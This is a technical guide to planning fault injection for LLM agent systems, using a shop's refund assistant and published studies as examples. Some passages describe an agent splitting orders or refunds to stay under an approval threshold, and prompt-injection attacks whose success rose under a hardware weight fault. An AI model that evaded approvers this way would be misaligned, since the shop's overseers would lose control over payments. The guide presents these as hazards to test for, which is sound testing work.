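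The team should choose which findings to follow up by injection based on what it has access to. An outside tester who can only change messages between components should concentrate on wrong information and lost commands, and report problems between teams without trying to inject them. A team that controls the training data can also use an FMEA of the training process and inject faults into that process. If managers are willing to take part in exercises, the team can also test late decisions and overloaded approvers.

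For the refund assistant, the shop should begin with an STPA of the payment command, led by someone who understands both the software and the refund team's work. The engineers responsible for the order lookup, policy search, memory and checking model should then do an FMEA of those components. The two analyses would take about three working days, at 10 to 12 hours each. If the shop has time for only one, it should choose the STPA, because the agent can pay a customer twice even when every component works as specified.

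## Turning the analysis into an injection plan

The STPA and the FMEA give the shop two worksheets of things that could go wrong, but a fault injector needs more exact instructions. For each entry, the team has to decide where to make a change, what to change, when to change it, and how to tell whether the run ended in a hazard.

### From worksheet entry to injection target

*Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh, 2018) is an early example of using STPA to plan fault injection, in this case for the driver-assistance system openpilot. The paper starts with an STPA of openpilot's two jobs, keeping a safe distance from the car ahead and staying in the lane. The control structure showed that the controller relied on the radar, the camera and the car's own sensors, so the faults were injected there. The triggers came from the context table.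 In one hazardous row, openpilot accelerates while it is already too close to the car ahead and still gaining on it, and the injector waited for that situation before corrupting the input. The false data came from models of how each sensor fails, and separate checks in the code recorded whether any of three hazards occurred.

The same translation works for an AI product:

| In the worksheet | In the injection plan |
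|---|---|
| Interface | Location |
| Failure mode (FMEA) or cause in a loss scenario (STPA) | Fault type |
| Context | Test case and trigger |
| Hazard | Check on how the run ended |

The injector can only change what the next component receives, so each cause has to be translated into its effect on that component's input before it becomes a fault type. *When Messages Go Wrong* disturbed the network beneath a team of agents in 3,600 runs and recorded what the agents noticed. Lost data, a broken connection and several other causes could all produce a timeout, so one fault type may cover them all. A fixed delay produced a late message in 58 percent of runs and a timeout in the other 42 percent, so this single cause may need two fault types.

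*EAST* (2026), a method for testing robots and other embodied AI in simulation, writes a fault as y′ = ω(y, θ), where y is the original content, ω is the kind of change, θ is its settings and y′ is the result. For the refund assistant, y could be the delivery date, ω "move the date later" and θ 60 days. Writing the settings down separately helps because a 60-day shift fools the agent only about orders of a certain age. *EAST* also requires at least one such change for every class of fault on its list. The refund team can't inject a fault from its worksheet unless it can define such a change.

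The tester sets up part of the context before the run, such as an order delivered 75 days ago. The rest is the event that triggers the injection, such as the first order lookup.

The check should use evidence that the fault can't alter. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, interrupted an agent's tool calls and recorded what happened in the system the agent was acting on, separately from the agent software's own log. The refund team can do the same with a test bank account. If the team relied on the assistant's own records, it would never detect H3, in which those records differ from what the shop paid.

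Here are four entries from the two worksheets after translation:

| Entry | Location | Fault type | Test case and trigger | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent pays for an invalid order (STPA) | Order database's reply | Delivery date 60 days too late | Order delivered 75 days ago; every lookup | Test bank shows a payment (H1) |
| Agent pays twice (STPA) | Payment tool's reply | 40-second delay | Valid order; first payment command | Test bank shows two payments (H1) |
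| Policy search returns an old rule (FMEA) | Search results for both the agent and the checking model | Text of the old rule | Order that the old and new rules treat differently; every search | Outcome breaks the current rule (H1, H2) |
| Memory returns another customer's notes (FMEA) | Notes from memory | Notes about an invented customer | Any refund request; first memory read | Invented details appear in the agent's reply (H4) |

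The invented customer should have an unusual address and surname, so that a program can search for them in the agent's replies. A person should still read some of the replies, because the agent might reveal the same facts in other words.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, August 2026) proposes a similar use of STPA for teams of AI agents that assist military commanders. The study, which reviews 240 documented testing practices, recommends injecting faults where one agent hands work to another, because an error gains authority each time an agent relays it. It adds, in a single sentence, that testers can select the handoffs from a sketch of the control structure informed by STPA.

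The study includes no worked example or experiment for this idea, so it isn't evidence that the approach finds more failures in LLM agents. A sketch would also show only where to inject a fault. Openpilot's triggers use speeds and distances that a program can read at any moment, but agents exchange text that they write during the run. The tester would still have to decide what to change in that text and when. Richard and colleagues do suggest producing the faulty text by altering a correct message from a clean run or replaying a message from an earlier failure.

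### Choosing the level

Testers can often inject a fault at more than one depth. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *AVFI*, built a tool that could corrupt a simulated car's sensor data, its hardware, the timing of its messages or the weights of its neural network, which are the learned numbers that determine its output. An AI product built around agents has five main levels:

| Level | Access the tester needs | Refund assistant example |
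|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A copy of the model | Change one weight in the input classifier |
| Model output | The software that calls the model | Replace the checking model's verdict with "approve" |
| Message between agents | The channel between them | Change the amount after the agent sends its proposal |
| Tool reply | A program between the agent and its tools | Change the delivery date in an order lookup |
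| Stored memory | Permission to write to it | Add a false "refund paid" note before the conversation |

Faults in the weights are the hardest to target. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) flipped two bits in one randomly chosen weight per run, using open models with 27 to 30 billion parameters. In one set of tests, attackers had planted instructions in the material the agent read. On average, the random faults hardly changed how often these attacks succeeded. But one fault that had let an attack through raised the success rate from 31 to 43 percent when it was repeated across the whole test set, and the agent still did its ordinary work about as well as before.

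A random search might take a long time to find another fault like that one. Weight faults are worth the effort for a company that runs large models on its own hardware. The shop has weights only for its small input classifier, and it could learn most of what it needs by changing the classifier's labels.

To inject a fault into a message between agents, the tester has to decide whether to change only the message or the sender's context as well. Suppose an agent proposes $40 and the tester changes the message to $80 on its way to the checking model. The agent's context still contains $40, so the agent may notice the discrepancy when the verdict comes back. Changing only the message imitates a bug in the channel. To imitate an agent that has misread the price, the tester also has to put $80 in the agent's context.

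Tool replies are the easiest place to start injecting faults. Like *AgentCheck*, the injector that Iannillo and colleagues built sits between the agent and its tools, so they didn't have to modify either. But changing the reply isn't always enough. If the agent sends a payment command and gets no reply, the tool may have lost the command, or it may have made the payment and lost the reply. Both cases look the same to the agent, but it should resend the command only in the first, so the tester needs a separate fault for each.

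Xu tested the second case by losing or delaying the reply after an action had taken effect. Simpler versions of the agent software repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials, while the full version never did, because it gave each action a fixed identifier that the target system could recognise. Blocking duplicates wasn't enough, because when Xu switched off the step that checks what happened after a crash, the software couldn't tell in any of 100 known cases whether the action had gone through. A refund team that counted only double payments would miss this failure, and the customer might wait indefinitely for an answer.

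Memory faults can spread from one run to the next. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent that retains information isn't the same test subject from one week to the next, even if nobody has updated it. If a false note from run 12 is still in memory during run 13, the tester can't tell which fault caused a failure. The simplest solution is to restore a saved copy of the memory before every run.

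### Standing in for causes inside a hosted model

The shop can corrupt the inputs and outputs of its rented LLM, but not its weights or training data. This restricts testing less than it seems to, because injecting a single wrong output can reproduce the effect of many different internal faults.

*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to driving systems. It defines a hallucination as a false perception that the car's controller treats as real. The framework changes the information that passes from perception to control, without altering the sensors or vision models. It can hide a vehicle, add a nonexistent one, blank out part of the view, shift a vehicle's distance or angle, or delay all the information. A hidden vehicle could represent a poorly trained vision model, a degraded image or a synchronisation error,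 and the tester doesn't need to know which.

Nascimento and colleagues ran 18,356 simulations of a car crossing an intersection, 8,695 of them without hallucinations. Hidden vehicles and blind regions multiplied the odds of a collision by about 5, invented vehicles by about 2.2 and delays by about 1.8. The settings mattered as much as the type of hallucination. Shifting the perceived positions 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds by about 7, but no shift to the left had a significant effect, so a team that injected only leftward shifts would have concluded that the error was harmless. These figures apply to one simple controller and one intersection, where the other cars all came from the same side.

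Their other main result is that permanent hallucinations reduced the average minimum distance between vehicles by 1.73 metres, from 8.62, but hallucinations alone can't explain that reduction. Each run in this group had only a 1, 5, 10, 25 or 50 percent chance of containing a hallucination, so about 18 percent of the runs had one. If the other runs were like the baseline, the runs with hallucinations would have needed an average reduction of 1.73 / 0.182 = 9.5 metres, which is more than the full 8.62. The baseline runs must have differed from the rest in some other way. The collision results are more believable, because collisions were no more common than in the baseline when the chance of a hallucination was 1 or 5 percent.

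For the refund assistant, changing a proposed refund from $40 to $80 could simulate a misread discount, a faulty new model version or a customer message that confused the agent. The test shows whether the checking model catches the error, whatever its cause.

An output fault is less severe than the internal fault it imitates, however, because the rest of the model still works. In experiments by Rubey and colleagues, each agent used the same damaged weight every time it called the model, and recovered from between 3 and 26 percent of malformed tool calls, depending on the model. An undamaged agent that receives one wrong output may well recover more often, so a test that changes a single output can make the product look more robust than it is. The tester can compensate by making the same change every time the model repeats the calculation. If the checking model uses the same LLM, the tester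 may need to change its verdicts too.

### From two worksheets to a ranked list

Suppose the shop's STPA produces 130 candidate faults and its FMEA produces 90, with 45 appearing on both lists. That leaves 175 distinct faults. All figures in this plan are illustrative.

Two entries are duplicates if they have the same location, fault type and trigger, even if the worksheets describe them differently. For example, "the agent gets wrong feedback about delivery" and "the database returns a wrong date" may be the same fault. The same fault type in two places should count as two faults. On the website administration tasks in *When Messages Go Wrong*, agents working in a chain still succeeded in 35 to 76 percent of runs after losing a message with an observation from a website, but they never succeeded after losing the message with the final evidence. An agent could often look again after losing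 an observation, but there were no more lookups after the final message.

The team then removes the 40 entries it can't inject, such as an approver who is too tired to read carefully or lawyers who announce a new policy late, which leaves 135 faults. It should list the removed entries as untested so that nobody assumes they were tested and passed.

The team ranks the candidate tests by severity first, then by how uncertain it is about the result. STPA has no severity ratings, so the team rates the hazard in each STPA entry on the scale it used for the FMEA. To measure uncertainty, it can ask three people who know the product to guess independently how many of 30 runs will end in a hazard. If all three guesses are close to 0, or all three are close to 30, the team will probably learn little from the test. If the guesses are far apart, at least one person is wrong about how the product works.

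| Fault | Severity | Three guesses (of 30 runs) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory returns another customer's notes | 9 | 2, 10, 25 | Inject first |
| Checking model approves everything | 8 | 0, 0, 1 | Combine with a wrong amount |
| Payment reply takes 40 seconds | 6 | 0, 12, 30 | Inject |
| Delivery date is 60 days too late | 6 | 8, 12, 20 | Inject |
| Policy search returns an old rule | 5 | 27, 29, 30 | Add a control, then inject |
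| Payment tool returns an error | 3 | 0, 0, 0 | Leave out |

The team can also keep the guesses and compare them with the results to find out which parts of the product it understands least. But multiplying the guesses by severity to get a single score would repeat the main flaw of the risk priority number.

### What 30 runs can show

The shop can do 3,000 runs with injected faults, which would take 50 hours at one minute per run. That is enough to test 100 faults 30 times each.

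Suppose a fault causes no hazard in any of its 30 runs. If the true rate of hazards is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^30. The highest rate still consistent with the result at 95 percent confidence is the one for which this chance is 5 percent:

(1 − p)^30 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

A fault that causes no hazard in 30 runs could still cause one in almost one case in ten. He et al. give an upper limit of 11 percent for a result of 0 in 30, because their slightly different calculation allows for error in both directions. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives a quick estimate of the upper limit. To show that the rate is below 1 percent, the team would need about 300 runs without a hazard, and would spend a tenth of its budget on a single fault.

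Thirty runs are enough to find common failures, though. If a fault causes a hazard half the time, the chance of missing it in 30 runs is less than one in a billion. For a fault that causes a hazard 5 percent of the time, the chance is 21 percent.

The team can save runs by stopping early when the answer is clear. If the first 10 runs with a fault all end in a hazard, the true rate is almost certainly above 70 percent, and the other 20 runs would be more useful elsewhere. The team should set the stopping rule before it starts, because otherwise it may be tempted to stop whenever the results look good.

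The 30 runs should also cover several orders, because repeating one order measures only how much the agent varies on that order. Nascimento and colleagues found that hiding or inventing the first car in the line raised the odds of a collision sixfold, while doing the same to the third car cut the odds to about a quarter of what they had been. Ten orders with three runs each would give the refund team more reliable results than 30 runs on one order.

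A large number of runs can contain little variety. Xu ran 7,513 trials on each of two computer systems, but replayed 96 saved model responses that contained only 42 different proposals. Replaying responses made sense for testing the software around the model, since every version of the software received identical commands. But a team that wants to know how its agent responds to a fault has to run the agent live.

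### Keeping room for random faults and pairs

If the shop injects only faults from its worksheets, it will learn nothing about the faults its analysts didn't think of. The plan therefore gives 70 of the 100 places to faults from the ranked list, 15 to random faults and 15 to pairs of faults.

The control structure has 3,240 possible single faults. Suppose 1 percent of them are dangerous, and a dangerous fault causes a hazard in half of its runs. If the team picks 15 faults at random and runs each 30 times, it has a 14 percent chance of including a dangerous one. If it uses the same 450 runs to try 450 different faults once each, it has about a 90 percent chance of seeing at least one hazard. Trying many different faults is therefore better for finding unknown dangerous ones. Repeats are useful for measuring a known fault, so when a random fault causes a hazard, the team can repeat it and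 ask why it wasn't on either worksheet.

The random runs also serve as a baseline for the 70 chosen faults. If the chosen faults don't cause hazards more often than the random ones, the analysis hasn't helped to find dangerous faults. Rubaiyat and colleagues made a similar comparison for openpilot and reported higher hazard coverage with the STPA triggers.

The plan needs separate places for pairs of faults because some faults are harmless unless a safeguard also fails. The 70 chosen faults alone form 70 × 69 / 2 = 2,415 pairs, so the team can't try them all. It makes sense to combine a fault in the agent's information with a fault in the safeguard meant to catch the resulting error. For example, the team could combine a wrong amount with a checking model that approves everything, or a wrong delivery date with an approver who accepts every request.

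Richard and colleagues describe a way to cover combinations with fewer tests, called combinatorial interaction testing. Each test sets many factors at once, and the tests together include every pair of settings. Ten factors with two settings each have 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen tests can cover every pair. The method assumes that most failures depend on only a few factors. Richard and colleagues note that nobody has confirmed this for systems of this kind.

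It also works better for varying test conditions than for combining faults. If one test contains five faults, the first may end the run before the others take effect. The refund team could use it to vary the order's age, the amount, the customer's language and the state of the memory, with a single fault in each run.

### Common mistakes

The most wasteful mistake is to set a trigger that the run never meets. Suppose the injector is set to act on the first order lookup after the customer mentions damage. The fault starts if the customer mentions damage in the opening message, but it never starts if the agent looks up the order only once, before asking what is wrong. *When Messages Go Wrong* excluded 318 of its 16,200 scheduled faults because they never reached their target.

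Low probabilities have the same effect. Nascimento and colleagues ran about 50 simulations for each combination of settings, so a permanent hallucination with a 1 percent chance of starting would have appeared in an average of about 0.5 runs per combination. They recommend that future studies report how many faults were activated.

The injector should record each change it makes. Xu's first trials with lost replies had no such records, so Xu couldn't tell whether the injector had dropped the reply or only delayed it, and had to run an additional set. The refund team should try each fault two or three times and check the records before it commits to 30 runs. If a fault later fails to start in some runs, the team can replace those runs, but it should report how many it replaced.

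Unrealistic faults also waste runs. If a tester moves a delivery date into the future, the agent may reject it for a reason that wouldn't apply to a real error. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing faults in agent systems, requires each injected fault to be a plausible failure in operation and to leave evidence in the logs. It also removes all markers that label a fault as injected before it tests a diagnosis method. The refund team should hide such markers from its agent too. To check realism, the team can mix altered order records with genuine ones and ask the engineer who maintains the database to pick out the fakes.

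Ready-made fault lists are a poor substitute for this work. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* describes a tool that can delay, drop or shorten messages, simulate timeouts and network errors, and return malformed replies. It has no built-in fault that returns a well-formed reply with a wrong date, so the refund team would have to add one, which the tool allows.

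A check that looks only for errors and alerts will miss silent failures. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, 21 percent of the failures with complete records gave no immediate sign, and the figure was 76 percent when a message had lost part of its content. In one of these runs, the final answer was correct even though the evidence for it had gone missing, so a check that compared only the answer would have missed the problem.

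He and colleagues tested several automatic checks on 120 runs with faults. A program that checked the format of tool replies detected none of the cases where an agent relied on false data. An LLM that knew what the fault was did much better, but it also reported that the agent had relied on the fault in 16 of 20 runs where the agent hadn't. The refund team should check results against the test bank account and the true order record wherever it can, and use LLM judges only for what can't be checked that way.

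The check also has to cover the whole run. In another part of the study by He and colleagues, 27 agents saw evidence against a false report only after they had relied on it, and 26 of them had stopped endorsing the report by the end. If a refund agent did this, its last message to the customer might be accurate even though it had already issued a refund based on the false report.

Finally, the team needs fault-free runs to tell which hazards its faults caused. Suppose the refund assistant makes a wrong decision in 2 percent of ordinary cases. A harmless fault would have a 12 percent chance of showing two or more hazards in 30 runs, so about 8 of the 70 chosen faults would look dangerous by chance. He and colleagues injected a fault into a task only if the same agent had first solved the task without it. *When Messages Go Wrong* matched each faulty run with a fault-free one and measured how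 often the fault turned a success into a failure.

If the shop's faults share 20 test orders, 30 clean runs of each would add 600 runs, or ten hours. The clean runs should use the same model version, settings and logging as the faulty runs. The team should mix the two instead of doing all the clean runs first, so that if the supplier changes the model halfway through, the change affects both groups.

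## Targets from incident records, failure taxonomies and automated search

STPA and FMEA depend on what the analysts can think of. A team can also choose faults from records of past incidents, from published lists of how AI systems fail, or by running a program that searches for dangerous faults. Incident records can contain faults that nobody on the team would have thought of, and published lists draw on failures in many other products. A search can find the exact value and moment that make a fault dangerous, which analysts can rarely work out by hand.

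### Faults that people have reported

In October 2026, Iannillo and colleagues released MCP-Injector, which injects faults in the same proportions as people report them. They collected 1,774 open-source repositories of tool servers, which give agents access to tools through the Model Context Protocol. After filtering, they had 57,240 discussion threads from these repositories about bugs and code changes. GPT-4o sorted the threads by what had gone wrong and how long it lasted, and two researchers labelled a sample of 117 by hand to check the categories.

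Most of the threads (42,411) didn't describe a failure. Without those and the unclear cases, 13,824 failures remained, in 18 combinations of failure mode and persistence:

| What the tool does | Permanent | Intermittent | Transient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns an error message | 9,075 | 669 | 97 |
| Returns well-formed but wrong content | 1,733 | 155 | 1 |
| Never replies | 963 | 167 | 4 |
| Returns content of the wrong type | 511 | 47 | 1 |
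| Makes a small slip in the content | 177 | 15 | 0 |
| Replies late | 157 | 51 | 1 |

Permanent error messages make up 65.6 percent of the failures. The three kinds of bad content, which can pass through a product silently, make up 19.1 percent.

Iannillo and colleagues then gave agents 25 tasks, using two sizes of the open model gpt-oss and three agent frameworks. They ran each combination three times without the injector, three times with the injector present but changing nothing, and three times with it injecting faults, for a total of 1,350 runs. An LLM judge scored the results. The average task score was 8.08 out of 10 when the injector changed nothing and 3.23 when it injected faults. The agents still finished 93 percent of the runs in which faults were injected, so a tester who checked only whether they finished would have missed most of the damage.

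The larger model, with 120 billion parameters, kept about the same share of its fault-free score as the one with 20 billion, so it was no more tolerant of faults. But the experiment gave it little chance to do better. The injector usually drew one permanent fault at the first tool call and applied it to every later call to every tool. In more than half of the runs with faults, the agent therefore received only error messages, so even an excellent model could not have retrieved the data.

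The scores also don't measure hazards. One agent admitted it couldn't reach a map search tool, offered to try another approach, and scored zero. Another converted units from memory without calling the required tool, and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task. The refund team would want the opposite ranking, because an agent that can't look up an order should say so rather than guess.

A bigger problem for choosing targets is that people tend to report persistent faults. A bug that recurs on every call is easier to reproduce and describe than a brief delay, which may be gone before anyone investigates. Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge this and call their mix of faults a stress profile. Only 9 of the 1,905 faults they injected were transient or intermittent, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about how agents handle such faults.

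This would be a serious gap for the refund assistant, because the agent pays twice when one reply from the payment tool takes 40 seconds. Only one of the 13,824 failures was a transient late reply of this kind, so a tester who drew faults from this profile would almost never inject it.

The number of reports also doesn't measure severity. For example, misdirected notes from memory have a far higher severity rating in the FMEA than a payment error. If the shop chose 30 faults in proportion to the reports, about 21 would be error messages, which its agent probably handles well already.

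Even a realistic mix of fault types can contain unrealistic faults. MCP-Injector imitates wrong content by replacing about a third of the words in a reply with random values. An agent may notice that an order record is garbled, but it has no such clue when a single date is wrong. The injector also can't cut a reply short or leave out part of a result, though the refund agent could make wrong refund decisions if a policy search omitted the exceptions to a rule.

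The shop's own incident records would be more useful, because they show which field was wrong and by how much, but outside records are better for finding problems the shop hasn't had yet. For example, *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a catalogue of 63 incidents in which deployed agents looped endlessly, retried without limit or used up their budgets. None of the refund assistant's three losses covers a huge bill from the LLM supplier, so the team might need to add a loss as well as a fault.

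### Lists of how agents fail

MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, is a well-known list of 14 failure modes for systems with several agents. It sorts them into three groups, which are flaws in the system's design, breakdowns between agents, and poor checking of results. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) developed the taxonomy from 150 records of agents at work and provides a dataset of more than 1,600 labelled records from seven agent frameworks.

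The refund team can go through the list and ask whether each failure mode is already on one of its worksheets. Here are six of them:

| MAST failure mode | Example in the refund assistant | On a worksheet? |
|---|---|---|
| Step repetition | Agent pays the same refund twice | Yes |
| Incorrect verification | Checking model approves a wrong amount | Yes |
| Loss of conversation history | Agent forgets that the customer is keeping one of two damaged mugs | No |
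| Failure to ask for clarification | Customer has two damaged orders, and the agent picks one without asking | No |
| Information withholding | Agent's request to the approver leaves out an earlier refund | No |
| Premature termination | Agent promises a refund and ends the conversation without paying | Only as "refund not issued" |

Most of the missing entries are easy to test. The tester can delete the message about the mug from the agent's context, or remove the earlier refund from the request to the approver. A new test case with no injected fault is enough to cover the customer with two damaged orders.

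MAST describes mistakes by agents, so it has no entry for a database that returns a wrong date. MCP-Injector's records cover only tool errors. A team that relied on either one alone would miss about half of what can go wrong between an agent and its tools.

Ranking MAST's failure modes by how often they appear in failed runs can mislead, because a mode may also be common in successful runs. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) used MAST to compare failed and successful runs of agents that carry out investigations. Incorrect verification showed the largest gap between the two. With Gemini 3 Flash, it appeared in 66 percent of failed runs and 14 percent of successful ones. Part of that gap follows from the definition, since an agent that approves its own wrong answer has verified it incorrectly. With GPT-OSS-120B, incorrect verification also appeared in half of the successful runs. To find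 out how much damage it does, the refund team would have to inject it, for example by replacing the checking model's verdict with "approve".

A list of failure modes based on one kind of system may not fit another. MAST comes from agents that share a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that keep their information private from each other, and some of the failure modes it reports have no counterpart in MAST. Two of these concern whether an agent discovers what another agent can do, which would matter if the refund assistant had to deal with an outside seller's agent. Three of MAST's failure modes, including loss of conversation history, don't arise in the same way when each agent keeps its own context.

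The way agents work together can suggest which entries to try first. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes a case study in which agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident forecast without checking whether the earlier ones had found real evidence. In another, agents criticised each other's forecasts until a correct minority view disappeared. The refund assistant works mostly in sequence, so unchecked evidence is the more likely problem.

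*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* lists six ways in which a group of agents run by one organisation can fail, even if each agent works well alone:

- One agent's error spreads as others build on it.
- Agents misunderstand each other.
- Agents built on similar models share the same blind spots.
- Agents talk each other into a mistake.
- An agent fails to consider what the others know or intend.
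- Agents pursue their own targets at the organisation's expense.

In the example given for the last of these, one agent tries to keep a retailer's shelves full while another tries to limit the cash tied up in stock. When the second agent requires approval for any order above $10,000, the first splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. The refund agent could avoid the approver in the same way, by paying a $300 refund as two refunds of $150. The refund team missed this because its context table covers one payment at a time. A tester could delay the approver's reply by two days and see whether the agent splits the refund.

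The same list helps the tester distinguish two possible causes of a bad verdict. If the checking model approves a wrong amount, it may share the agent's blind spot, or the agent's confident explanation may have persuaded it. The tester can submit the same wrong amount with and without the explanation. If the model rejects the amount only when the explanation is missing, the explanation caused the approval.

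For products with a single agent, *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) lists 15 failure modes of LLM applications. In one, a company saves money by switching to a weaker model or shortening the context, and the resulting loss of accuracy may not trigger an alert. The shop could simulate this by switching the agent to a cheaper model halfway through a conversation.

### Predicting which faults are dangerous

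A program can also search for dangerous faults. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) describes an early example, DriveFI, which injected faults into Baidu's self-driving software, Apollo, in a simulator. Each fault changed one output of one software module for a single camera frame, for example by applying full throttle or removing a pedestrian from the car's list of obstacles. With 41 fault types and 2,400 frames, each driving scenario had 98,400 possible faults. Simulating them all at nine minutes each would have taken 615 days.

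DriveFI predicts the effect of each fault and simulates only those that look dangerous:

1. **Measure safety.** The safety margin is δ = d_safe − d_stop, where d_safe is the distance to the nearest obstacle in the car's path and d_stop is the distance the car needs to stop. The car is safe while δ is above zero.
2. **Record normal runs.** The team runs each scenario without faults and records the software's variables at every moment.
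3. **Draw a Bayesian network.** This is a diagram in which the probable value of each variable depends on the variables that point to it. The arrows follow the flow of data through the software, from perception to planning to the controls, and connect each moment to the next.
4. **Train the network.** Data from runs with and without random faults show how strongly each variable affects the others.
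5. **Predict the effect of a fault.** For each recorded moment, the program sets one variable to its faulty value and calculates the car's most likely speed and direction a moment later.
6. **Recalculate the margin.** The equations of motion give the new stopping distance. If δ was above zero before the fault and is zero or less afterwards, the fault goes on the list for simulation.

In step 5, the program has to treat the fault as an intervention. In normal driving, a high throttle suggests that the road ahead is clear, because the software accelerates when it detects nothing in the way. When a fault forces the throttle up, the high throttle gives no information about the road. DriveFI therefore cuts the arrows that point to the faulty variable and keeps the recorded values of everything the fault can't affect.

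One example shows why the timing of a fault matters. A car is travelling at 33.5 metres per second when another car moves into its lane, reducing the first car's safety margin from 20 metres to 2. At that moment, a fault raises the throttle from 0.2 to 0.6 and causes a crash. With the earlier margin, the car might well have had room to recover.

DriveFI identified 561 faults as dangerous in three scenarios in less than four hours. When Jha and colleagues simulated them, 460 caused a hazard, for a hazard coverage of 82 percent. All 460 were in 68 of the 7,200 frames, such as those where the software first registered a pedestrian. DriveFI found no dangerous faults in the scenario where no other vehicle was in the car's lane.

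By contrast, 5,000 random injections over several weeks caused no hazards. This comparison overstates DriveFI's advantage, because the random faults were different. The three scenarios had 295,200 possible faults, at least 460 of them dangerous, so 5,000 random choices from that list should have included about eight dangerous faults. But in 2,400 of the random experiments, the injector flipped bits in the graphics processors running NVIDIA's software, and only 1.9 percent of those faults changed the commands to the car's controls.

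The four hours also cover only the predictions. The simulations took another 54 hours, and training the network required random injections. DriveFI was still far faster than simulating every fault, which would have taken 1,845 days for the three scenarios. Jha and colleagues don't report how many dangerous faults the network missed, so 561 can't be taken as the total.

An LLM agent is harder to search in this way. A car's safety margin is a distance, and engineers can use the laws of motion to predict how it will change, but they have no equation for predicting how an agent will respond to a sentence in a policy document.

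### Searching before the hazard analysis is finished

While DriveFI starts with a definition of danger, SAHARA (Simulation-Aided Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment) uses injected faults to help engineers discover and rate hazards. *Machine Learning-based Fault Injection for Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment* (Oakes, Moradi and colleagues, 2021) adds an automated search to SAHARA and tries it on a cruise control system that keeps a safe distance from the car ahead.

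The engineer chooses the fault's location and type, in this case a speed sensor that sticks at one value. A reinforcement learning program, which improves by trial and error, then chooses when the sensor sticks and at what value. Its reward is higher when the car is going faster, the car ahead is closer and the collision happens earlier. The engineer sees the resulting crash in a simulator, and another program suggests a risk rating based on the force of the collision and how much time the driver had to react.

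A complete run took about 20 minutes. The search caused a serious crash on a dry road, in rain and on a wet road at night, and each crash received the highest risk rating. The reward favoured the worst possible crash, so the ratings show how bad a stuck sensor could be rather than its usual effect. Oakes and colleagues warn that a poorly chosen reward could make the search miss a hazard, and that even a successful search may not find the worst case.

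The shop could do the same during its STPA meetings. If two people disagree about whether a false note in memory could lead to a wrong refund, a tester could inject such a note and find out within minutes.

*FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that tests systems with several LLM agents without needing a worksheet. An LLM reads the product's source code and writes down what each agent should do, which tools it should use, in what order the agents may act and when they should stop. FLARE then runs the product many times with small changes, such as switching an agent to another model, changing how much the model's answers vary, or altering the order in which the agents start. Changes that lead to new behaviour become more likely in later runs. One LLM compares the logs with the written expectations, and another checks its findings.

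FLARE found 61 failures in 16 small open-source products, and only 5 of them were crashes. In one failure, an agent that was supposed to analyse property in Rome analysed Milan instead. In another, an agent that made short videos couldn't end the job because a setting prevented any agent from taking two turns in a row.

Three older testing tools each found between two and six crashes and no other failures, but they had no way to detect other kinds of failure. One of them covered all the individual agents' expected behaviour, as FLARE did, so it may have triggered some of the same failures without recording them. When Hui and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 3 Pro as the LLM inside FLARE, the number of non-crash failures rose from 56 to 67. FLARE's success may therefore owe more to how it evaluates runs than to how it searches.

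FLARE doesn't change tool replies or the messages between agents, so it wouldn't give the refund agent a wrong delivery date. It would be most useful before fault injection starts, to find ordinary bugs that might distort the results. The team could also check its own control structure for missing arrows by comparing it with FLARE's description of the agents.

### Adding these sources to the refund plan

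The shop should keep STPA and FMEA as the basis of its plan because they connect each fault to a loss. It can then use incident records to estimate how often faults happen, taxonomies to find missing entries, and automated search to choose each injected fault's exact value and timing.

**Occurrence ratings.** Suppose the shop's logs contain 40 error messages from 10,000 order lookups. The logs don't show how many lookups returned wrong data, because nobody noticed. In the records behind MCP-Injector, error messages of all durations made up 71.2 percent of failures and bad content 19.1 percent. If the same ratio held for the shop, about 11 replies would have had bad content (40 × 19.1 / 71.2). The true number is probably higher, since people can report only the errors they notice, but 11 is a better starting point than zero for an FMEA rating.

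If the team has seen a failure only in tests, it can follow *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* and multiply the measured rate by a safety factor. With a rate of 2 percent and a factor of 3, for example, it would score the failure as if it happened 6 percent of the time. The less the test resembles the real product, the larger the factor should be.

The team should make its own lists before reading the taxonomies or an LLM's suggestions. It should then try to connect each taxonomy entry missing from its lists to an arrow in the control structure and to a hazard. If an entry describes something that could happen but has no matching arrow, the diagram is probably incomplete. If an entry can't lead to any of the hazards, the team may have missed a loss, such as the supplier's bill, or the entry may not apply.

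Incident records can supply exact values to inject. The STPA marked a wrong delivery date as dangerous when it makes an old order look recent. Suppose the shop's incident records show that one courier's system sometimes swaps the day and the month, so 6 April becomes 4 June. On 20 June, an order delivered on 6 April is 75 days old but appears to be 16 days old, inside the 30-day return window.

A short program can apply this swap to every order from the past year and check whether the policy's answer changes. On 20 June, the swap makes an order that is too old look recent only if the shop delivered it on the sixth of January, February, March, April or May. If deliveries are spread evenly over the year, a tester who picked orders at random would need about 73 tries to find one. The program does what DriveFI's network did, but it needs no training because the return policy is a precise rule.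 It can't show whether the agent will follow that rule, so the tester still has to run the agent on the orders the program finds.

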